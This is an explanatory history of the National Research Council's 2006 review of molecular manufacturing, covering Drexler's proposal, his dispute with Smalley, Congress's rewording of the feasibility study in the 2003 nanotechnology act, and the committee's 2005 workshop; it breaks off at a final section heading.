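# The National Research Council's 2006 review of molecular manufacturing

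## What was molecular manufacturing, and why was its feasibility disputed?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed method of building products with molecular machines, which would bring reactive molecules together at chosen places, one reaction after another, until the object matched its design down to the atom. Nobody has built such a system. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published the idea in 1981 and argued for decades that it can work, while a number of prominent chemists argued that it cannot. In 2003 the US Congress ordered a study of a related question, which the National Research Council addressed in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of federal nanotechnology research. The committee also considered Drexler's broader proposal and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would ultimately be able to do.

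### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually mix substances in a flask, where heat keeps the molecules moving and enough of them collide at the right angle and with enough energy to react. This method gives chemists little control over where on a large molecule another molecule attaches. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler, then at the Space Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed replacing chance collisions with mechanical placement. A tool would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to the chosen spot and keep it there while a bond formed. This kind of chemistry is called mechanosynthesis.

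Drexler started from the molecular machines found in living things. Bacteria swim with the help of a rotary motor, enzymes hold molecules in position while they react, and ribosomes make proteins by stringing amino acids together in the order that a strand of RNA encodes. He wanted to design new proteins that would do such jobs on command. Proteins need water and mild temperatures, so he would then use the protein machines to build a second generation of machines from stiffer material. These would be able to work in a vacuum, at high or low temperatures, and with far more reactive ingredients.

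In 1981 chemists could not yet predict how a natural protein folds, which was an obvious objection to the idea of designing new ones. Drexler replied that an engineer can choose proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain. He wrote that anyone who denied the feasibility of advanced molecular machinery had to maintain that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build their successors. He admitted that he was arguing by analogy and not by proof, much as we accept that a clock could be made from zirconium without first seeing the drawings. This is a fair argument that such machines are possible in principle, but a much weaker one about how long the work would take or how well the machines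 would run. Drexler himself warned twice in four pages against underrating the time and effort.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought molecular manufacturing to the general public. It described a machine he called an assembler, which would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. He expected these developments within ten to fifty years. He made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis. That book, as quoted in a Slashdot review, defines molecular manufacturing as the construction of objects to complex atomic specifications through sequences of reactions that non-biological molecular machinery directs.

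Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reproduced Drexler's sketch of a single step. The tip of a tool carries a reactive carbon group. The tool moves this group to a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the group inserts itself. The tool then twists a quarter turn, which breaks one of the two bonds still tying the carbon to the tip, and pulls away, which breaks the other and leaves the carbon behind. In a factory, conveyors would feed huge numbers of these tools, and successively larger devices would join small parts into bigger ones until the products were large enough for a person to pick up. Computers would control the whole process. Drexler estimated, from calculations in *Nanosystems*, that each tool could carry out about a million reactions a second as reliably as the switches in a computer.

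### Self-assembly, and the research that Washington paid for

Molecular manufacturing would build things the way a robot arm in a car plant fits a door, by picking up each part, carrying it into position and fixing it in place, but at the scale of molecules. Molecular self-assembly instead relies on random thermal motion and selective binding to arrange molecules into ordered structures. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler compared it to shaking a box of car parts and finding a finished car inside. This wouldn't work with cars, but molecules assemble this way constantly. Biologists have mixed the separate proteins and DNA of the T4 virus, which infects bacteria, in a test tube and got working viruses. Each protein has bumps, hollows and sticky patches that fit its proper partners, so the right pieces stay together when random motion makes them collide.

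Drexler saw self-assembly as a first step toward guided placement. In his 2003 letters he proposed using it to make crude molecular machines in liquid, using those to gain some control over placement, and then building machines with more control. Self-assembly works in every living cell, but that leaves open whether guided placement would work. The difference matters here because an earlier House bill included a question about molecular manufacturing by name, and the final law did not.

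Most of what people call nanotechnology is not molecular manufacturing. The word covers research on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of ten hydrogen atoms side by side. Materials can behave differently at that size, and much of the research involves studying and using those differences. US agencies that funded such research began informal talks in the mid-1990s and formed a working group in 1998. In March 1999 its members proposed an initiative with a budget of half a billion dollars, and in January 2000 the government established the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI).

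The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) coordinates agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, which pay for their own research. The National Research Council reported that these agencies planned to spend about $1.05 billion in 2006, including some $706 million on basic phenomena, nanomaterials, and nanoscale devices and systems. No budget heading covered molecular manufacturing. The $47 million "nanomanufacturing" line was for producing nanoscale materials and devices in quantity. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) listed products then on sale, including stain-resistant clothing, clear sunscreen and antibiotic bandages, and described most of them as evolutionary. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that later looked into Drexler's proposal, similarly distinguished existing nanotechnology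 from molecular manufacturing. Carbon nanotubes and microscopes that image single atoms count as nanotechnology, but nobody can program them to manufacture large objects.

### Three senses of "feasible"

People who disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible did not always mean the same thing by "feasible." A machine is feasible in principle if physical law allows it, buildable if there is a known route to it from existing tools, and practical at scale if it runs fast, cheaply and reliably enough for industry.

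A machine that physics allows may still be impossible to build with the tools and money available at the time. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in England in the 1800s that was feasible in principle, since brass gears can compute, but he never managed to build it. Drexler blames endless redesign, trouble with accurate manufacturing, and critics who were watching the budget.

Molecular manufacturing would also be hard to scale up. Scanning probe systems, instruments with an atomically sharp tip, can already move single atoms on a surface. But a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and one tip placing an atom every second would need more than a million billion years to make that gram. At Drexler's rate of a million reactions a second, with one atom placed per reaction, it would still need about 1.6 billion years. Finishing in an hour at that rate would take some 14 trillion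 tools working at once. That is too many to make by hand, so the proposal depends on machines that can make more machines. If one tool could copy itself, and each copy did the same, 44 rounds of doubling would produce enough.

### What hung on the answer

On 9 April 2003 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded, gave testimony titled *Molecular Manufacturing* to the House Committee on Science. The institute promised medical devices that rearrange molecules inside the body, goods made cheaply and without pollution from common materials and solar energy, and low-cost access to space. It estimated that a focused project would take 10 to 15 years. The institute was an advocate for the technology, and it assumed in all of these claims that the machines would be practical at scale.

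Self-replication inspired both the hopes for molecular manufacturing and the fears about it. The best-known fear was "grey goo", the popular name for runaway replicators that convert living matter into more of themselves. Drexler himself raised the danger in a 1986 book, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the subject. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". His book also proposed precautions, such as replicators that could make only a limited number of copies or that needed a special "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. By 2003 he was describing factories that contained no free-roaming replicators. The Foresight Institute told the House committee that it considered deliberate abuse a worse problem than accidents, and its concerns included rapid weapons production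 and mass surveillance.

A good deal of public money was also at stake. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote about the dangers in *Wired* in April 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* brought them to a wider audience in 2002. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University and a leading advocate of federal nanotechnology research, believed that such talk threatened public support for the field. *The New Atlantis* (2004), a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, argued nearly the reverse, that politicians backed nanotechnology because they had Drexler's vision in mind and would have cared much less about stain-free trousers. Both claims may be true, but either way Smalley's side had something to gain from a finding that molecular manufacturing was impossible. Drexler's side wanted a funded project of its own, and the institute complained that without agreement on feasibility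 there would be neither a project nor any serious study of its consequences.

### Drexler and Smalley

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to hold all the atoms involved in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Other scientists shared his conclusion, though the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* dismisses their claims as unsupported. Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. Smalley replied that the tools must then resemble enzymes, which he said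 work only in water and so cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his factories contained no enzymes. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list". He also accused Drexler and those around him of having "scared our children". *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published the whole exchange on 1 December 2003.

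Neither man won. Smalley's objection about fingers applied to a design that Drexler had not proposed, and his claim about water was too broad, since chemists carry out many controlled reactions without any. Drexler wrote to the magazine in June 2004, in a letter that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had found nobody willing to endorse the claim about water. Smalley's better objection was that a positioned tool could perform only a short list of reactions. Calculation and experiment can establish how many reactions such a tool can perform and how often each one goes wrong, but Smalley offered neither. He said that the machines were impossible, but his best argument supported only the weaker claim that nobody knew how to build them. Drexler pointed to the analysis in *Nanosystems*, but he had no working tool to show.

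### Why the National Research Council

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both of his letters, and the Foresight Institute had already asked the House committee for a hearing before "unbiased physicists". Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The act required the NNI's coordination office to arrange with the National Research Council (NRC) for a review of the programme every three years. The first review included the feasibility study.

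The NRC conducts studies for the US National Academies. The oldest academy, the National Academy of Sciences, is a private society that Congress chartered in 1863 on the condition that it report on scientific questions whenever a government department asks. The Academy set up the NRC in 1916. For each study, the NRC recruits a committee of unpaid experts, who read the literature and question witnesses but do not normally run experiments. It sends the draft report to outside reviewers before publishing it. Congress turns to the NRC because few legislators can judge a dispute about reaction chemistry, and because the agencies that spend the money would otherwise be evaluating their own work. The NRC had already reviewed the NNI once, in 2002.

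## What did Congress ask, and how did the question change before it became law?

The feasibility study began as a few lines in a large spending bill. On 13 February 2003 Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Committee on Science, and Michael Honda, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, introduced H.R. 766. The NNI had until then rested on decisions by two presidents, and the bill would write it into law and authorise money for it at five agencies. The bill also provided for outside experts to review the programme every three years, but it did not include a study of molecular manufacturing until the House added one in May. When the bill became law in December, it no longer contained the phrase "molecular manufacturing".

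### The House clause

On 9 April the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the social consequences of nanotechnology. Its official report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), lists four witnesses: the director of a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, where Smalley worked; a political scientist from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; the president of the Foresight Institute; and Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. The witnesses wanted the public to have a say in how the technology developed. They also wanted researchers on ethics and the environment to concentrate on the most technically feasible scenarios, so someone had to work out which those were. The Foresight Institute had already asked for physicists to judge the scenario it cared about.

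The committee met to amend the bill on 1 May, about three weeks later. David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, proposed adding a feasibility study to the outside reviews, and Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposed adding a study of safe nanotechnology. The members adopted both by voice vote and seem to have found neither controversial. The only amendment that split them in a recorded vote, 22 to 19, concerned spending levels and the choice of an advisory committee. The committee's report doesn't include Wu's reasons for wanting his study, but the timing and subject suggest that the Foresight Institute's testimony had some effect.

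Wu's amendment became section 8(b) of the bill, under the heading "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". Within three years of the law's enactment, the National Academy of Sciences would have had to find out whether "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale" was technically feasible. The clause gave the reviewers four tasks:

1. Examine the current state of the technology for molecular manufacturing.
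2. Determine the key scientific and technical barriers to achieving it.
3. Review current and planned research that might bring it closer.
4. Develop, "insofar as possible", a consensus on whether it was technically feasible. If it was, estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda for getting there.

This was a fairly good question because even reviewers who thought the idea was nonsense would have had to identify what stood in the way, which would have given Drexler's side something specific to answer. The parts about barriers and research bear on whether the machines can be built, and the estimate of a commercial date bears on whether they are practical at scale. The words "insofar as possible" allowed the reviewers to report that they disagreed.

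The main flaw was that nobody defined molecular manufacturing. Taken alone, the opening sentence could describe the work of any drug company, since chemists already make useful materials by joining atoms into molecules. Only the later tasks, which refer to "achieving" molecular manufacturing, show that Wu meant something that did not exist yet.

Sherman's amendment became section 8(c), which allowed six years for a study of whether the country needed standards, guidelines or strategies to keep nanotechnology safe. The section listed seven subjects: self-replicating nanoscale machines, the release of such machines into natural environments, the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development", encryption, defensive technologies, the use of nanotechnology as "human brain extenders", and its use in developing artificial intelligence. The committee did not explain the entries, and some are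 unclear. "Distribution" presumably referred to who would get access to the technology.

The committee members were more willing to order studies than to fund research. Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas also asked them to reserve at least five percent of the bill's money, about $118 million over three years, for work on social and ethical questions, but the committee voted that down.

### The House vote

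The House debated the bill on 7 May, and the Congressional Record (2003) shows that the feasibility study attracted little attention. Boehlert talked about cancer treatments, better sensors and a trillion-dollar market. Many members praised universities in their own districts. Wu submitted a statement about a nanoscience centre at Portland State University and his separate amendment on regional research partnerships, but he did not mention molecular manufacturing.

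Sherman did mention molecular manufacturing, which he described as making a host of new products "molecule by molecule". He counted genetic engineering ("wet" nanotechnology) and computer engineering ("dry" nanotechnology) as parts of the same field, which is why he wanted artificial intelligence in a nanotechnology bill. He thought that either kind of engineering might create new levels of intelligence that could become our protector or our competitor, or might regard us as pets. He compared the situation with 1939, when Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about nuclear fission, less than a decade before the world had to deal with nuclear weapons. He did not expect superhuman intelligence to arrive in the 2000s, but he thought that working out a response would take more than ten years. He also said that he was prolonging his speech to give Boehlert's speakers time to reach the floor.

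Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, was more guarded. He thought some of the worries about nanotechnology were science fiction, but he considered the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment a real issue.

The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19. The study was only one part of the bill, which was for $2.4 billion of research over three years and had support from the president, industry and the universities. The margin is therefore weak evidence that members wanted to know whether molecular manufacturing could work.

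### The Senate bill

The Senate had its own bill, S. 189, which Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had introduced in January with George Allen, a Republican from Virginia. The U.S. Senate's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) contains both the version Wyden introduced and the one that the Senate commerce committee, under John McCain, approved in September. Both provided for the NRC to evaluate the nanotechnology programme every three years, with the first evaluation set for 10 June 2005. Neither version included a feasibility study or mentioned self-replicating machines.

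In September the Senate bill still had no version of the House's question, so McCain's committee had not reworded it. The committee's bill defined nanotechnology as building large structures "atom-by-atom", with their molecules organised in new ways, which is closer to Drexler's proposal than to most of the research the bill would have funded.

The term "molecular self-assembly" first appears in the published texts on 18 November 2003, in amendment 2202, which Allen and Wyden offered as a replacement for the whole of S. 189. That day's Congressional Record (2003) contains the full text and the senators' statements. The sponsors had clearly negotiated with the House beforehand. Wyden credited "bipartisan and bi-cameral cooperation", and Ted Stevens of Alaska explained that the new text omitted specific funding for the National Institutes of Health at House members' request. Staff presumably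 exchanged drafts in the preceding weeks, so the phrase may be slightly older than the amendment.

The Senate agreed to the amendment that day without a recorded vote. The House passed the same text later in the month, and President Bush signed it on 3 December. Because the chambers had settled their differences in advance, they did not need a conference committee, which reconciles two versions of a bill and normally publishes an explanation of its choices. Congress therefore did not have to explain officially why the study had changed, and none of the senators whose statements appear in the record mentioned the change.

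### What changed

The 2003 Act divides the two studies in the same way as the House bill, so the texts are easy to compare.

| | House bill, section 8 | 2003 Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility study** | | |
| Heading | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| Question | Is making materials and devices at the molecular scale feasible? | Is molecular self-assembly feasible as a way of making them? |
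| State of the technology | Required | Dropped |
| Scientific and technical barriers | Required | Dropped |
| Review of relevant research | Required | Dropped |
| Consensus on feasibility | Required "insofar as possible" | Dropped |
| Commercial timeframe and research agenda | Required if feasible | Dropped |
| Deadline | Three years after enactment | First triennial review, due 10 June 2005 |
| **Safety study** | | |
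| Aim | "Safe" nanotechnology | "Responsible development" of nanotechnology |
| Self-replicating machines | Listed | Listed |
| Release of such machines into nature | Listed | Listed |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | Listed | Dropped |
| Encryption | Listed | Listed |
| Defensive technologies | Listed | Listed |
| Effects on human intelligence | "Human brain extenders" | "Enhancement of human intelligence" |
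| Use in developing artificial intelligence | Listed | Listed |
| Deadline | Six years after enactment | First triennial review, due 10 June 2005 |

In the Act, Congress kept the opening sentence of the House clause almost word for word but inserted "molecular self-assembly for" before "the manufacture". This narrowed the question from whether people could manufacture things at the molecular scale by any means to whether they could do it by self-assembly.

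They also removed all four tasks. The change of subject does not explain this cut, because a review of barriers and current research would have been just as useful for self-assembly as for molecular manufacturing. A likelier explanation is that John Sununu, a Republican from New Hampshire, had complained in the Senate that the bill required annual, biennial and triennial reports with overlapping contents, and that such reports drained money from the research itself. He thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate his views. Reducing the detailed description of the study to one sentence, and requiring the NRC to do it only once, would have suited him, but his complaint gave him no reason to replace molecular manufacturing with self-assembly.

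The safety study no longer matched the feasibility study. The drafters deleted the safety study's entry on molecular manufacturing, which was the last mention of the term in the Act, but they kept self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Congress was therefore asking for guidance on these machines, though it no longer asked whether anyone could build them. A study of self-assembly would not have answered that question, because molecules that arrange themselves into an ordered structure do not gain the ability to copy themselves by doing so.

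The new deadlines made this worse. Under the House bill, reviewers could have spent three years on feasibility and then used their findings in the safety study. The House committee had also suggested that separate panels might be best for these studies. The Act made both studies part of the first review, which was due about eighteen months after Bush signed it.

Congress also changed who would commission the work. The House wanted the White House science office to arrange it with the Academy, and the Senate bill gave the job to the head of the National Science Foundation. The Act gave it to the NNI's own coordination office, so the programme under review would arrange its own reviewers, though the office would not be in charge of the findings.

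Elsewhere in the Act, Congress became more willing to discuss distant possibilities. Another of Sherman's amendments had led the House to list "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" among the concerns that the programme should address. The Act refers to artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The House committee had rejected a proposal for citizens' panels on social and ethical questions, but the Act names such panels as one way to gather the public's views. Sununu thought this emphasis excessive. He mentioned fears of nano-machines that attack or dominate people, and called the possible dangers "remote and avoidable".

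The drafters took molecular manufacturing out of both studies but left in superhuman AI and self-replicating machines, which also sounded like science fiction. This makes the deletion look deliberate.

### Who wanted the change?

Suspicion has centred on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies. The alliance's Nathan Tinker told the journalist Howard Lovy what the group had said to McCain's staff. His colleague Mark Modzelewski mocked the idea that a cabal had got rid of the study and said that scientists and Congress had no interest in it.

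Tinker's account is good evidence that the alliance talked to the right people, since he had no obvious reason to invent a conversation that would annoy Drexler's supporters. Wyden told the Senate on 18 November that the alliance supported the amended text (Congressional Record). The alliance probably had a motive too, since companies selling coatings and sensors had little to gain from an official study of a technology that much of the public associated with grey goo. None of this proves that the alliance caused the change. McCain's staff may have heard the same advice from others, or may already have shared Smalley's low opinion of Drexler's ideas.

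Modzelewski was right that what happened can be explained without a cabal. A trade group that talks to Senate staff about a bill affecting its members is doing ordinary lobbying, and Wyden publicly mentioned the group's support. But Modzelewski's claim that Congress had no interest is wrong as it stands. The House Committee on Science adopted Wu's amendment, and the committee's report also called for work on the ethical concerns raised by "molecular assembly technologies". Among scientists, Smalley was hostile to the idea but interested enough to write two letters arguing with Drexler about it.

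Still, Modzelewski was nearly right. Wu did not defend the study on the House floor, Sherman was almost the only member to raise the subject there, and no senator expressed regret in a statement when the study was dropped, so a few conversations with staff could have been enough to remove it.

A drafter may also have mistaken "self-assembly" for a more respectable name for molecular manufacturing, since to someone who isn't a chemist it can sound like machines that assemble themselves. That would explain why the next paragraph of the Act still mentions self-replicating machines. But this is only a guess, and it fits poorly with the removal of "molecular manufacturing" from the safety list without a replacement.

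### Was the new question empty?

Three critics objected that Congress had ordered experts to find out whether self-assembly was feasible when laboratories were already doing it every day. They were Philip Ball, a British science writer; Glenn Reynolds, an American law professor; and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which promoted the study of molecular manufacturing.

They were right on the plain meaning of the words, since biologists had assembled working viruses in test tubes long before 2003. Members of Congress also had evidence from their own debate on 7 May, when Melissa Hart of Pennsylvania put into the Congressional Record a list of nanotechnology research under way at the University of Pittsburgh. The first item was the self-assembly of nanotubes and nanorods.

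The change to a question about self-assembly can be read more sympathetically. Chemists could build simple things by self-assembly, but it was much less clear that it would be practical at scale for complicated products. Molecules that stick together by chance tend to form regular, repeating patterns, while a computer chip needs an irregular layout with very few mistakes. In 2003 it was an open question whether factories could achieve that by self-assembly at a reasonable cost. Congress had good reason to care, because the Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, mostly for research of the existing kind. Reviewers would also have had experiments to judge, whereas Drexler could offer only designs and calculations. And since Drexler proposed to start with self-assembled machines, any limits the reviewers found would have mattered to his plan too.

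That is a decent argument for studying self-assembly, but it does little to justify dropping molecular manufacturing. The House clause already required a review of relevant research, which would naturally have included self-assembly as a possible route. The sympathetic reading also doesn't easily explain the deleted tasks, since anyone who wanted to learn about error rates and costs would have kept the instruction to identify barriers. Under the final wording, the NRC could have complied by answering "yes" and citing some chemistry.

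The NRC's committee also chose to examine Drexler's proposal. The law no longer required a commercial timeframe, a research agenda or a list of barriers, so the committee could decide how much of the House's original question to answer.

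## Who judged the question, and what evidence did they hear?

The NRC gave the feasibility study to the same 23 people who were reviewing the rest of the NNI. They held one workshop on the subject, from 9 to 11 February 2005, where Drexler and some of his critics spoke. They then reached their conclusions in private.

### How an NRC study works

Every NRC study begins with a statement of task, which lists the questions the committee must answer. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, staff usually work this out with the sponsor, and the NRC's governing board must approve it. For this review, Congress had already written the questions, so the NRC copied section 5 of the 2003 Act. That section contains thirteen items on the programme's management, spending and results, followed by the sentence about self-assembly and the safety study. The National Science Foundation, one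 of the agencies under review, paid for the work.

Staff then collect suggestions for members, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list for public comment. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) distinguishes bias from a conflict of interest. Members may hold strong views as long as the committee as a whole is balanced. A conflict of interest is a stake, usually financial, that the study could directly affect, and it normally keeps a person off the committee. The policy also excludes people from a committee whose central purpose is to evaluate their own work, though they may give evidence to it. That rule would probably have kept Drexler off any committee set up to judge *Nanosystems*.

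Since 1997, federal law has forbidden agencies to use advice from an Academy committee that a federal official managed or controlled. This mattered for the 2006 review because the NNI's own coordination office had to arrange it. The office could tell the committee what it hoped the study would cover, but the members did not have to agree.

NRC committees collect most of their evidence in public and deliberate in private. They try to agree on a single text, but any member may publish a dissent. Outside experts then comment anonymously on the draft. The committee must answer their comments but need not accept them, and the sponsor cannot suggest changes. Twelve people reviewed this report, including George Whitesides of Harvard and Stephen Maebius, a lawyer who had spoken to the committee about patents. The NRC did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the final draft.

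These safeguards do not always work. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a campaign group, studied how the Academy chose its panels and reported serious breaches of the rules on conflicts of interest and balance.

### The committee

James Williams, who chaired the committee, was a professor of materials science at Ohio State University. He specialised in titanium, nickel and aluminium alloys and had worked for General Electric and Boeing. Cherry Murray, the vice chair, was a physicist who ran science and technology at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The other members included chemists, engineers, a biochemist, an expert on defence against biological weapons, an economist, a lawyer and the pastor of a community church in Long Beach, California.

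This was a sensible mix for a committee that also had to judge the NNI's management, its economic effects and the safety of nanoparticles, but it was less suited to the feasibility question. Murray had worked on the physics of surfaces and Alan Goldstein of Alfred University on protein engineering, but none of the 23 published biographies mentions moving atoms with a scanning probe or designing molecular machines. The members therefore had to rely on their witnesses more than a specialist panel would have.

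A few members had ties to people in the dispute. Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize for private spaceflight, advised the Foresight Institute. Edward Moran headed the nanotechnology practice at the accounting firm Deloitte and was executive director of the New York State NanoBusiness Alliance. The national NanoBusiness Alliance had talked to McCain's staff about the Senate bill. Thomas Theis was a research director at IBM, which also employed Don Eigler, the bluntest critic at the workshop. Under the Academies' policy, these ties were possible biases that other members could balance. Moran's post came closer to a conflict of interest, because the policy also takes account of organisations that a member serves as an officer or director. The NRC kept all three men on the committee.

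Nobody signed the feasibility chapter. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* includes a guess that Diamandis, by then on the institute's board, had a big role in it. The chapter offers some support for this, since it compares Drexler's work with a 1903 paper on rockets by Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, and Diamandis had won a Russian award named after Tsiolkovsky. Goldstein probably contributed too, since the chapter discusses "biomolecular-materials composites", a term that his biography credits to him.

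### The committee widens the question

The NRC did not publish transcripts of the workshop. The best public account comes from Adam Keiper, the managing editor of *The New Atlantis*, who attended and sent dispatches to Howard Lovy's blog, NanoBot. Keiper considered the Act's question about self-assembly meaningless, so he was pleased whenever members ignored it.

Keiper also made at least one serious mistake. He first reported that Clayton Teague, the director of the NNI's coordination office, had told Drexler "I agree with you very much" after Drexler called large-scale molecular manufacturing feasible. After seeing part of the unpublished transcript, Keiper found that Teague had been answering someone else on a different subject, and he corrected the dispatch, blaming hasty note-taking. He also described Harry Lipsitt of Wright State University as a committee member, but Lipsitt is not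 on the final list. Lipsitt may have left the committee, or Keiper may have been wrong. The dispatches are therefore good evidence of the general argument but weaker evidence of who was replying to whom.

The attendance list includes 18 of the 23 members, but not Williams. On the first day, Teague and Celia Merzbacher of the White House science office described how the NNI worked. According to Keiper's *Molecular manufacturing back on the table* (2005), they also warned the committee to concentrate on a few subjects relevant to the programme and leave the more distant possibilities alone. One member replied that the key question was whether some form of molecular manufacturing would revolutionise how people make things. Goldstein said that if the committee did not look into it, "we can all go home!" Several others had made similar remarks by the end of the session.

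Goldstein had a point, since biologists could already have answered the question in the Act. But the members were choosing to take on a much harder question than the one Congress had given them, and they had less freedom than usual to do so. Reviewers are supposed to check that a report does not go beyond its statement of task.

The committee gave a calmer explanation in its report. It first divided the official question into two, one about materials and one about devices. "After further discussion", it added a broader question about systems that could build complex products from many components with molecular precision, because it said it could find no "bright line" between self-assembly and more complicated manufacturing. It gave the example of a bacterial ribosome, whose parts will assemble themselves in a test tube. A cell needs other ribosomes and much other machinery to make those parts,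 so a study of how ribosomes are built could not sensibly stop at self-assembly. This is a better argument than Goldstein's because it starts from the words of the Act.

Congressional staff did not explain the charge to the committee until 23 March, six weeks after the workshop. The speakers that day included staff from the House and Senate committees that had handled the legislation. Their remarks are not public, but the wider question remained part of the study.

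The Act told the committee to consider, as part of the safety study, the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The committee declined, saying that assessing such futuristic topics would be "premature and speculative at best". It said it had focused on subjects with at least some reliable data. Molecular manufacturing barely met that standard, and the committee seems to have included it mainly because members thought it was important.

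### Arguments over words

The second session was meant to establish a common language. John Randall of the company Zyvex tried to define self-assembly, molecular manufacturing and several related terms, and concluded that people in the field would probably not agree on the definitions. Ari Requicha, who worked on molecular robotics at the University of Southern California, thought the official size range for nanotechnology was too broad because it included thin films, and too narrow because it excluded the placement of single atoms.

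Chris Phoenix compared molecular manufacturing with quantum computing and argued that it deserved similar respect. Keiper wrote that Phoenix saw no real-life developments coming in either field. A comment under the dispatch, evidently by Phoenix, denied this and said that neither field had got beyond toy demonstrations. Even this overstated the progress of molecular manufacturing. Another reader pointed out that physicists had already run quantum algorithms in the laboratory, whereas nobody had demonstrated a single step of mechanosynthesis with the kind of molecular tool described in *Nanosystems*.

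### Drexler and the other witnesses

Drexler spoke on the second morning. Keiper (2005), in *Molecules, machines and miracles*, reported that Drexler showed an animation of a desktop factory to make clear that he was not proposing nanobots, goo or magic. He also showed a slide of a boulder, which stood for a nanoparticle, the kind of thing the government was funding, and a pocket watch, which stood for the machines he wanted to build. He admitted there was an enormous "implementation gap" between existing tools and the ones he needed, and he accused the NNI of discouraging people from trying to close it.

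Several members pressed Drexler on the theory. Paul Schaudies, a microbiologist, said that biologists still could not explain much of what happens inside a cell, and asked how anyone could then solve the problems of molecular manufacturing. Drexler answered that "engineers deal with the knowns" and do not have to clear up every scientific mystery first. Engineers do generally work this way, but the committee was trying to find out whether enough was known about molecular manufacturing.

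Drexler then joined a panel with Eigler, Peter Cummings and Ralph Merkle. Eigler, who had spelled out "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, told the committee that he was probably its only witness to have physically assembled a molecule without using chemistry or biology. He called molecular manufacturing "supposition, or speculation", compared it to the ancient Greeks' ideas about flying with feathers and wax, and said that nobody needed an Apollo project for it. Drexler objected that such language would discourage people from proposing research.

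Another comment on the blog, apparently also by Phoenix, complained that Eigler had offered rhetoric instead of technical criticism. Keiper's account supports the complaint, since it contains no calculation or experiment that Eigler used against the idea. Eigler's opinion was still worth something because he had spent years moving atoms one at a time, and he did not think getting from there to factories was a matter of engineering.

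Cummings, of Vanderbilt University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, raised a more specific problem. The thermal motion of molecules around and inside very small machines constantly jostles them, and Cummings had studied whether these fluctuations might make a nanomachine run backwards. He conceded that the problem was "not a showstopper". His testimony was among the more useful because he had looked for a fundamental obstacle and said he had not found one. He left open how much extra energy a machine would need, or how much speed it would lose, to keep running forwards.

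Merkle, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that people lacked the will to consider bolder ideas. That might explain why so little work had been done, but it was not evidence that the work would succeed.

One member asked what the panellists would do with unlimited resources, and only Drexler answered. He wanted better tools, demonstrations that nanoscale components could be assembled and made to move, and a first-generation machine similar to a ribosome. Eigler's side did not need a plan, but Merkle's silence is harder to excuse.

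The afternoon speakers included Carlo Montemagno of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Christian Schafmeister of the University of Pittsburgh. Keiper found their talks too technical to describe. The committee's report cites experiments by both. Montemagno and his colleagues had modified a rotary protein motor so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. Schafmeister had helped make short molecular chains with specific rigid shapes, which the committee thought might be useful for building precise three-dimensional objects.

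Committee member Thomas Hartwick, who had spent decades in the aerospace industry, gave perhaps the clearest hint of how the committee would judge the calculations. Keiper quoted him as saying that people should dream big dreams, but that it drove him crazy when they made computations without considering the problems of manufacturing.

On the last day, David Berube of the University of South Carolina said that molecular manufacturing was at least 50 years away and that public money should therefore go to more immediate research. Neil Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, expected it "a lot sooner". Keiper's dispatch does not give a basis for either estimate. Neither forecast is surprising, since Berube was finishing a book called *NanoHype* and Jacobstein's institute existed to promote the technology.

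### What the committee did not hear

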